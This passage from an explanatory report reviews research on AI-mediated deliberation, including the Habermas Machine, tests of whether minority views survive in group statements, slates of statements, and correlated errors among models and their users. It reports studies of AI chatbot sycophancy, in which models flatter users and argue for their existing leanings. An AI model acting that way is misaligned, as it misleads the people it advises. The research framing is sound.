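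The researchers' main defence is that common ground, as the 2026 paper defines it, consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement could therefore say that the neighbours agree on the need for homes and disagree about the tax. This is close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus, and it answers part of the complaint about forced agreement. But it does not fit how the researchers measured success in 2024, when they asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is a question about belief. Their index also gives no credit when neighbours remain split 3–2 but now understand exactly where they differ.

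Tessler and colleagues also warn that in a large group, a system designed to win endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For a town of 1,000 people, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the text at every level to see where a point had disappeared. Another problem they raise is that participants might game the system. Dan, for example, could pretend to oppose every possible tax to get a bigger concession. They have not yet worked out how to detect or discourage such gaming, which would matter more in a real decision than in a paid experiment.

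### Later experiments and systems

Tessler and colleagues found that group agreement rose in all three main cohorts and in the virtual assembly, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers have since tested parts of the idea in different settings.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were novices, as in the 2024 study. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than they did. It also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that it helped people reach better deals for both sides was only marginal.

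Satisfaction is an even weaker measure of what a mediator contributes, because participants may be just as content without one. The 2026 paper cites participants' favourable comments on the Habermas Machine as an encouraging sign. In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, however, people with no facilitator rated their satisfaction 4.5 on average, as did those with either type of AI facilitator. Ratings for feeling heard were 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one.

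Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the remaining participants will be those most inclined to trust AI-drafted statements, which could make the statements look more persuasive than they would be to the public as a whole.

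Newer systems change what the AI does. *Agora* (2026) describes one that uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus themselves, instead of drafting it for them. An evaluator could then test whether people have become better at finding consensus, which is a more demanding standard than whether they like a paragraph. *Habermolt*, by contrast, delegates participation to AI representatives, arguing that systems like the Habermas Machine still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Two representatives may agree without their users having read any of the argument, so the organiser still has to ask the users what they think.

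## Checking whether minority views survive in the group statement

Suppose the neighbours' meeting grows to 20 people. Fourteen support the second-home tax and six, including Dan and Elif, oppose it. A mediator drafts a group statement, and 15 people endorse it. Those 15 could include anywhere from one to all six opponents, so we can learn little from the total about whether the statement represents them.

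Whether the statement represents the opponents also depends on what "represent" means. The statement might give their view some weight, for instance by proposing a lower tax than the supporters wanted. It might include their reasons, such as Elif's point that some owners live on the rent. The opponents might recognise their own view in the text, which only they can judge. Or they might get a statement of their own. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another. A lower tax gives Dan's view some weight, but if he thinks it is wrong to tax inherited houses at all, it does not address his reason.

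### The minority's weight in Habermas Machine statements

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the Habermas Machine gave minorities their fair share of weight. Using the agree–disagree scale from their test for slant, they estimated which mixture of majority and minority opinions came closest to each statement's position. In simplified form,

statement = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

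where w is the minority's weight. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group was in the minority, and in the initial statements w was 0.29. After participants had written critiques, it rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the minority. Participants themselves tended to move the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

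The result is good evidence that the machine did not simply write for the larger side. But a position on a scale says nothing about reasons. Put the 14 supporters of the tax at +1 and the six opponents at −1. A compromise that weights everyone equally would be at

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The scale measures only how far a text leans toward agreement, so two very different statements can both score 0.4. One might be "We support the tax, but owners who inherited a house or live on the rent should be exempt". Another might be "On the whole, we think the tax is probably a good idea". The formula gives the minority a weight of 0.3 in both, even though the second contains nothing that any opponent said and a lukewarm majority might have written it alone. If the weight rose to 0.36, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.28, but an extra "probably" might lower the score as much as an extra reason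 would.

The weights are also averages over many groups. If half the statements ignored the minority and the other half gave it twice its share, the average could still be 0.29. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing rather than a point between the original opinions.

The outside raters provide a more direct test. They found the machine's first drafts no better than the human mediators' at including the minority view, but they did not rate the revised statements, where the minority's estimated weight was higher.

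A reason can also disappear before anyone votes. Tessler and colleagues say they did nothing to make the machine's candidate statements diverse except prevent exact duplicates. If no candidate statement mentions owners who live on the rent, no voting rule can select one that does. Even if one does, the model that predicts Elif's ranking may get it wrong, which the researchers think is more likely for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

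### What DeliberationBank measured

A summary of hundreds of opinions has to leave a lot out, so minority views may be more likely to get lost there than in a statement for a group of five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest test of this. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions, written by 300 Americans for each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone and how people would change tipping.

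Five AI models then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized subsets of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them, six per summary. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Judges also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these judgments to train a small language model as a judge that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used the judge to compare 18 AI models, all since replaced by newer ones. The scores for minority opinions are therefore the judge's predictions, and nobody asked the people who wrote those opinions whether the summaries represented them.

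To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

| | Self-reported minority | Semantic outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People who say their opinion differs from that of most Americans | The tenth of opinions whose meaning is most unusual, according to software |
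| Gap in representation, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 on average |
| Gap in representation, AI | About 0.02 | 0.04 on average |

The gap is the difference between the average scores of non-minority and minority opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers looked for outliers on all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was similar for every model (0.031 to 0.040).

These gaps are larger than they look, because the researchers fitted the human ratings, which ran from 1 to 5, into the middle half of the 0-to-1 scale to leave room for the comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 rating points on the 1-to-5 scale, and 0.036 is about 0.3. The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

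As a check, the researchers picked opinions at random, in the same proportion as the outliers, and compared them with the rest. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the larger gaps do not come from comparing a small group with a large one.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the order in which the opinions were listed affected two models' summaries, and found no consistent advantage for any position. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that summaries also depend on this order.

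### Who counts as a minority

The two definitions pick out mostly different people, since fewer than 10 per cent of those who met at least one met both. On tariffs, the published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people met both, compared with about 12 if the definitions were unrelated. People evidently have little idea whether what they wrote is unusual.

Some people who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, such as that they were unsure about the tariffs and wanted more data. A summary may score badly for such a person because their opinion contains little to represent. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out the kombucha use, so it is not always unfair to represent some people less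 well than others.

Neither definition picks out the losing side of a vote. On tariffs, the software grouped people by whether they expected a positive effect, a negative effect or neither, then looked for outliers within each group. In the neighbours' town, it would compare the six opponents only with one another. If Dan's reason were the usual one among opponents, he would not count as an outlier, even though he is outnumbered. An organiser who wants to know how the losing side fared should compare the two sides, using the positions people gave in the first survey.

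### Letting an AI model judge the summaries

A general-purpose AI model can read thousands of opinions overnight, but its ratings of how well a summary represents each participant may not match people's. Zhu and colleagues gave several such models the same instructions as the human judges. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was at most 0.4 on each of the four qualities, and much lower for the smallest models. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings. Only one person made each rating, so the study cannot show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

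The trained judge did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. That still leaves more than three quarters of the variation in those ratings unexplained. The trained judge was weakest on representation, the quality that matters most here. Its ranking of the five models that wrote the original summaries correlated at 0.6 with the human ranking on that quality, which could easily happen by chance with so few models.

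Random errors in the judge's scores would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but a systematic error would not. The judge may give low scores to any opinion phrased in unfamiliar words, even when the summary covers it. The random-sample check cannot detect this, because opinions picked at random are mostly ordinary. Writing the missing minority reasons into some summaries by hand would be a better check. If the judge still scored those opinions lower than the others, part of the gap would be the judge's error. Until someone does this, the consistent direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size.

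### Several statements instead of one

A single group statement has to fit the opponents' view into the same text as the supporters'. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a slate of several statements, which may contradict one another, with a guarantee that large enough groups get one. If n people share k statements, a group is large enough when it has at least n/k members.

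The guarantee works by matching each person to one statement, with equal numbers matched to each. The slate fails if anyone can find a group of people and a statement, which need not be on the slate, such that:

- the group has at least n/k members
- every member would give that statement at least a certain rating
- every member gives the statement they were matched to a lower rating than that.

With 20 people and four statements, n/k is 5. Suppose eight of the 14 supporters want the tax to pay for homes for local families, while the other six think owners of second homes should contribute to local services. Each person rates statements from 0 to 6 by how well the statements capture their view. In each round, an AI model looks for a statement and five of the remaining people such that the lowest rating among the five is as high as possible. Those five are matched to that statement and left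 out of later rounds.

| Round | People left | Statement | Matched to | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Tax second homes to pay for homes for local families | 5 who want homes | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | Tax second homes because their owners use local services | 5 who want a contribution | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | No tax, because it would hurt people who inherit a house or live on the rent | 5 opponents | 6 |
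| 4 | 5 | Tax only houses that stand empty all year | 3 who want homes, 1 who wants a contribution, 1 opponent | 3 to 5 |

If all four statements had favoured the tax, the six opponents could have pointed to the statement in round 3. They would all have rated it 6 and their own statements much lower. Because six is more than five, the slate would have failed.

The number of statements determines how small a minority the guarantee protects. Among 20 participants, four opponents qualify for protection if the slate has five statements, but not if it has four. With a single statement, only the full group of 20 qualifies, so the guarantee doesn't protect any minority. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because a slate passes as long as it serves one member of each qualifying group well.

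The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. Fish and colleagues found that its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the model finds statements with only 80 per cent of the support that the best possible one would have, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of a statement. That raises the minimum from five people to 6.25, so the town's six opponents would no longer be guaranteed a statement.

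In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion. They surveyed 100 Americans and produced five statements from their answers. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

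This result is impressive, but the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings, to make the average as high as possible. They also had GPT-4o, the model behind their method, write five statements directly from the same answers, and 78 of the 100 people rated their statement from that slate just as highly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having five statements instead of one, and less from the procedure that produces the guarantee. The procedure did leave fewer people with a shared complaint. The largest group that would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate had five members, compared with nine for GPT-4o's own slate. A group would have needed 20 members to break the guarantee.

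Separate statements can also make a minority look larger than it is. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite. If each side gets a statement of the same length, a reader may think the group was evenly split. Their version therefore gives each opinion space in proportion to its support, so the nine would get 90 per cent of the words. It beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving an American city, but they measured satisfaction using GPT-4o's predictions rather than people's ratings. General-purpose models predicted people's ratings poorly in DeliberationBank, so this is only weak evidence that people would prefer the slates.

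### One statement for every faction

A slate shows where people stand, but a party or a town may still need a single text. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tried to write statements that covered all the factions inside a Swiss political party. He built AI agents to stand in for individual lawmakers, using their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. A mediator model drafted several statements on a bill. For each draft, the agents reported what it got right about their lawmaker's position, what it left out and what it distorted, and gave an overall verdict. The mediator used this feedback to revise the best-rated draft.

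Gudiño-Rosero converted the verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5 and counted a faction as covered if its average rating was at least 3.75. A statement that covers two of four factions has 50 per cent coverage, whatever their sizes. This protects small factions more than a proportional rule would, but a faction of two lawmakers can count as much as a faction of 20.

On 12 bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the statements often covered more of a party's factions than its official press releases did, mostly among left-wing and centrist parties. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the mediator could revise its statements to get higher scores from the agents that rated them. Parties also write press releases to win over voters, and may leave out internal disagreements on purpose. No lawmaker rated the statements, so it is still unknown whether real factions would feel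 better represented.

### A procedure for checking a statement

None of these scores can replace reading the statement alongside what the minority said. For a meeting of 20 people, this takes an afternoon.

The check should start before the mediator writes anything. Two people read the private opinions and list every distinct reason on each side, with the number of people who gave it. The dissenters then check that the list states their reasons correctly. If the evaluators make the list after seeing the mediator's draft, they can easily overlook whatever the draft left out.

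Next, two people who did not write the statement look for each reason in every version of it. They can borrow Gudiño-Rosero's categories and mark each one as present, missing or distorted. The result for the town might look like this:

| Reason | People who gave it | First draft | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: homes for local families | 8 | Present | Present |
| For: owners use local services | 6 | Present | Present |
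| For: empty houses attract vandals | 2 | Present | Present |
| Against: unfair to people who inherit | 4 | Missing | Present |
| Against: some owners live on the rent | 2 | Distorted | Distorted |

Any short text leaves something out, so the table also lists the supporters' reasons for comparison. The statement includes vandalism, which two supporters mentioned, but describes the rent that two opponents live on as "lost profits", so lack of space doesn't explain the difference well. A single case could still be an accident, so an organiser with many groups should compare how often reasons with similar support survive on each side.

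The evaluator should then ask the dissenters in private whether they endorse the statement and whether it gives their main reason correctly. Elif might accept a statement that misdescribes her view to keep the peace, or reject one that describes it perfectly. The evaluator should also report endorsement separately for each side. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a bridging score, which is the lower of two groups' rates of agreement. If the 15 people who endorsed the town's statement were 13 of the 14 supporters and two of the six opponents, overall endorsement is 75 per cent but the bridging score is only 33 per cent. Vague wording did not raise this score in the paper's four Pol.is datasets.

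An organiser who doubts that dissenters read the group statement closely can use Bakker and colleagues' test and show some of them a version that omits their reasons for dissenting. If dissenters rate both versions the same, their approval is poor evidence that the statement represents them.

Finally, the organiser should offer the dissenters their own statement, as many citizens' assemblies do with a minority report. They should write it themselves or approve every word, since a mediator that distorted their reasons once may do so again. In a group of 20, a sentence about a late mother's flat identifies Elif, so she should decide whether to include it. The town should print the dissent next to the group statement, with the 14–6 split above both so that readers don't think the group was evenly divided.

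The other participants should rate the dissent too. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar check for important decisions, in which participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's slate, and reject the slate if one of those statements shows that the slate breaks the guarantee. With a single group statement, the town could count how many of the 14 supporters also endorse the dissent. If five of them accept that people who live on the rent need protection, the point had support on both sides and belonged in the group statement.

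## Agreement among people who consult the same AI model

The five neighbours who stayed at home in the snow never heard one another's views, but each asked the same adviser and all voted yes. An evaluator has no transcript of a discussion to read. A secret ballot would not change the result, because the neighbours had put no pressure on one another. Their agreement is common-source convergence, and its value as evidence depends on how many separate judgments went into it.

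### Counting independent opinions

Suppose 100 residents estimate how many empty houses the second-home tax will bring back into use. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out in the average. If the residents all consulted one source, some of the errors do not cancel. For n people, the average is about as precise as one from this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

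Here r is the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. With 1,000 people, it is 4.98.

Each person's error has a shared part and a personal part. Suppose the variance of a typical error is 100, with 20 from the shared part and 80 from the personal part, which gives a correlation of 0.2. Averaging over 100 people cuts the personal part to 0.8 but leaves the shared part at 20, because that part is the same for everyone. The average is therefore typically off by 4.6 houses, compared with 1 house if the errors had been independent.

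This would not be visible from the survey alone. A mistake that everyone makes adds nothing to the spread of their answers, so the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 2 houses either way, when the true margin is about 9. To estimate r, an evaluator has to ask many questions with known answers and check whether people tend to get the same ones wrong.

Consulting the same source can make people more accurate while making their agreement weaker evidence, so answers can be good even when the effective number is low. If five neighbours are each right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If they all copy an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, they do better, but a 5–0 vote is weaker evidence. Five independent neighbours who all said yes would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time, if yes and no were equally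 likely at the outset. Five who copied the adviser would always vote 5–0 and be right 90 per cent of the time.

### Does AI advice bring people together?

AI advice may drive people apart, because AI models tend to be sycophantic: they flatter users and supply arguments for what they already seem to think. If Ana hears that the tax is a good idea and Dan hears that it is a terrible one, they should end up disagreeing more than they did before.

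Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, and others did not, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks and began each by saying which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to chat with an AI for about three minutes first, or to chat with a version instructed to be more supportive. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, also chosen at random.

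The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the average decisions of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen. The more supportive chatbot left the gap about as wide as it was without a chat, so sycophancy does reduce convergence.

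The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and most people chose the one they were leaning toward. In such a task, a chat that only made some people choose more randomly would also narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's degree of certainty, the overall convergence fell to 0.13.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that people converged mainly because the chatbot gave them useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, a chat reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which would be surprising if it had only added noise. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts, more arguments against the user's leaning, or a number close to the right answer. It did not narrow more in longer conversations, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. They also suggest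 that regular users expect sycophancy from the chatbot and discount it, which fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest.

The gain in accuracy is the best evidence for this account because it rests on random assignment. The researchers acknowledge that the links with what the chatbot said are only correlations. For example, people who are unsure may both ask for more facts and be more willing to change their minds.

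Accuracy also cannot explain why the gap narrowed about as much on tasks with no correct answer. In the $3 task, for example, the researchers doubled whatever people gave. The chatbot could have brought givers and keepers closer together by reminding them of this, which would have helped them act on their own values, or by steering everyone toward a certain level of generosity. People became more confident in their decisions on these tasks, which fits both possibilities. Their guesses about what others would choose also moved closer together, so some may have taken the chatbot as a guide to what is normal.

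Comparing users of two models could help show whether people converged on their own considered values or were drawn toward the model's. Conlon and Schwardmann report that both models narrowed the gap, by 0.24 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for GPT-4o, and that the difference between them could be due to chance. Comparing the average amounts that each model's users gave would be more informative. If, for example, GPT-5.2 users gave $1.50 on average and GPT-4o users gave $1, part of the convergence would be toward the model. Even identical averages would leave some doubt, because OpenAI made both models. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that AI may reinforce people's views on subjects closer to their identity, such as politics.

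### Panels of AIs and moral dilemmas

People who do not trust a single AI can ask several, but then they face a majority, as Asch's subjects did. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or wanted a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

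The most useful figures for detecting conformity come from cases where a participant was right at first and most of a three-AI panel was wrong. The table shows how often participants kept their correct answer in those cases.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 32% | 65% |

A single AI that agreed with the participant made a large difference, much as a single ally did in Asch's experiments. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. But the AIs were not very independent of each other, since they were simple models trained on the same 500 cases and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations. Panels of three made people slightly more accurate than a single AI did on two of the three tasks, and panels of five brought no further gain.

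Some participants said they took agreement among the AIs as a sign of accuracy, which is informational influence, and others described pressure to go along. However, average ratings of pressure were low, at most 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AIs more intelligent, switched more often. Only 3 of the 12 correlations for panels were significant, so the study provides stronger evidence about how often people conformed than about why.

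Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied conformity on moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They randomly divided 165 people in Russia into four groups. One group answered without hearing anyone else. Another first heard the answers of other people on a video call, who were all working with the researchers. The other two groups first heard what they believed was an AI but was actually an operator playing recordings. One of these groups heard only answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of reasons for each. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the people on the call or the supposed AI gave answers that most people would reject. The supposed AI that gave reasons influenced participants about as much as the people on the call did, and significantly more than the one that gave none.

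Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. Among those facing the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those facing the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the human majority only in public, but accepted the AI's reasoning. If they are right, a secret ballot would remove much of the human majority's influence and almost none of the AI's.

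That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Each group had only about 40 people, too few to show that the AI and the human majority had equal influence. The paper's account of its conformity score is also confusing, because the reference answers reportedly came from the group that heard nobody, yet closeness to those answers counts as conformity. A match between spoken and written answers is not by itself a sign of persuasion, since someone who ignored the AI completely and had no group to please would also give the same answer twice. A retest some weeks later would have helped show whether anyone's moral views had changed.

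### A shared guide before the discussion

People may also consult the same AI before they meet, as some did in Li and colleagues' experiment. All three members of each group had done the same task beforehand: reflecting with the chatbot, writing alone or watching the irrelevant video. Individual opinions moved about equally far in all three conditions, but the distance between a group's most extreme members shrank most after the chatbot. It fell during the discussion by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 after writing alone and 0.37 after the video.

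Better preparation could explain the difference. Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher for quality, mainly in groups whose members had started on opposite sides. Before the discussions, chatbot users also said they understood the other side's reasons better. However, the same model, Google's Gemma, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of reasoning it had encouraged. This is less of a concern because Li and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages.

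Using the same chatbot could also explain the agreement. All three members of a group had answered questions from the same model, with the same instructions, so they may have arrived with the same considerations in mind. The chatbot's neutral instructions make this less likely than it would be with an ordinary model. But the measure of convergence starts after the reflection, so it leaves out any convergence that the chatbot caused before the members met. Li and colleagues could include this earlier convergence by comparing the groups from the first survey onward.

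The ranking may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues report tests of whether each condition converged, but not of whether some conditions converged more than others. The chatbot groups converged by only 0.19 points more than the video groups, whose result implies a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way. A larger study could include groups whose three members each use a guide that runs on a different model. If those groups converged as much as groups with one shared guide, preparation would be the better explanation.

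### When AI agents stand in for people

*Habermolt* describes a platform where a user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and then writes opinions for them in later deliberations, so users need not take part themselves. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649), on a measure of meaning that gives identical texts a score of 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

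Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people willing to be interviewed may already have more distinctive views. Still, users are unlikely to correct an agent that gives the model's view instead of theirs. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. An organiser who treats 54 such opinions as the views of 54 people may be counting the model's view many times.

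Shao replaced whole groups of people with AI agents. Each agent started with the answer that a real participant had given to the Wason task before discussing it, and the agents then discussed the task with each other. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the matching AI groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode. Shao also reworded the puzzle so that the model could not just recall the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, 99 per cent of groups still agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

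Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it had depended on the agents seeing one another's answers. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, even though the agents had started from different people's answers. Most reasoning-mode groups got the original puzzle right, so shared ability probably accounts for much of this agreement. But on the reworded version, the agents still agreed when they could no longer solve the puzzle. Simulations like these would lead an organiser to greatly overestimate how often residents would agree.

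### How similar different models are

Using several models instead of one may not be enough to make opinions less alike. *Habermolt* gives a first hint of this. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were as alike as those from the platform's own agents.

The best-known evidence on open-ended questions comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 such questions. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, and some models produced identical phrases.

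Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had asked people the same questions, and their answers might also be quite repetitive. This objection also applies to the *Habermolt* scores, although the opinions written after interviews provide a rough baseline there.

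Questions with correct answers give clearer results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

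In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from that of most human annotators, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. The comparable effective number for people was 5.8, so their errors were also correlated, but much less.

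The correlation depends on the task and the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers, which makes them worth 3.5 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly gives even less independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

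Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation, but that may barely reduce the number of shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 per cent of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2 per cent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' internal activity rather than their written answers, and found almost exactly this drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. With different families, shared mistakes fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one reading method, and rose from 8.4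 to 8.9 per cent with another. Using more accurate models would reduce shared mistakes more than using more varied ones.

### Assigning people to different models

An organiser can find out how much of the agreement depends on the model by assigning people to models at random. Suppose 300 residents read the briefing on the second-home tax. Then 100 consult model A, 100 consult model B, and 100 use no AI. Everyone privately estimates how many empty houses the tax will bring back into use.

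| | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33 | 144 |
| Model A | 40 | 64 |
| Model B | 28 | 64 |
| A and B users together | 34 | 100 |

Within each model's group, the variance falls by 80, from 144 to 64. When the evaluator pools the two groups, it falls by only 44, because model A's users average 40 and model B's users average 28. The other 36 points, nearly half the convergence within each group, came from people moving toward whichever model they were given. If the town had given everyone model A, it would have seen the full fall of 80 and an average of 40, with no sign that model B would have produced an average of 28.

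An organiser can use two models to find out whether participants' answers depend on the model they consult, but needs several to estimate how large such differences usually are. The models' share of the variation can then be estimated in the same way as for human mediators. The models should come from different developers, and participants should not discuss the question with users of another model before they answer.

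If both groups had ended at 40, they might have learned the same facts or picked up the same mistake. The organiser therefore needs some questions that at least one model is known to get wrong. Local details are a good source of such questions. The organiser can ask each model about them many times before the event and keep the questions it reliably gets wrong.

Suppose model A's answer wrongly states that the tax applies to newly inherited houses, while model B's answer includes the five-year exemption. At first, half the residents in each group believe that the tax applies. Afterwards, 80 per cent of A's users and 20 per cent of B's users believe it, while nothing changes among those who used no AI. In each group of users, three in five of those who initially disagreed with the model adopt its answer, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement among a model's users is therefore no sign that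 its answer is true. If only one in ten of those who disagreed with A had adopted its answer, people would have been checking it, and their agreement would deserve more trust.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check for factual questions whose answer nobody knows yet. The organiser can put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as that the tax will bring more than 30 houses back into use and that it will bring back 30 or fewer. If two models both accept both claims, the organiser can tell that they share at least one mistake without knowing which claim is true. But the check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

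There is no answer key for whether the tax is fair, so the organiser has to rely on comparing the models. If A's users come to think it fair and B's users do not, the town has learned more about the models than about its residents. If both groups move the same way, the models may still share a lean. Comparison with the group without AI can show only how far people moved, not whether they had good reason to. Participants should also say which considerations changed their minds, and whether they still accept them after seeing the other model's answer. Before any real vote, the organiser should tell A's users about the exemption.

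## What goes wrong when agreement is the target

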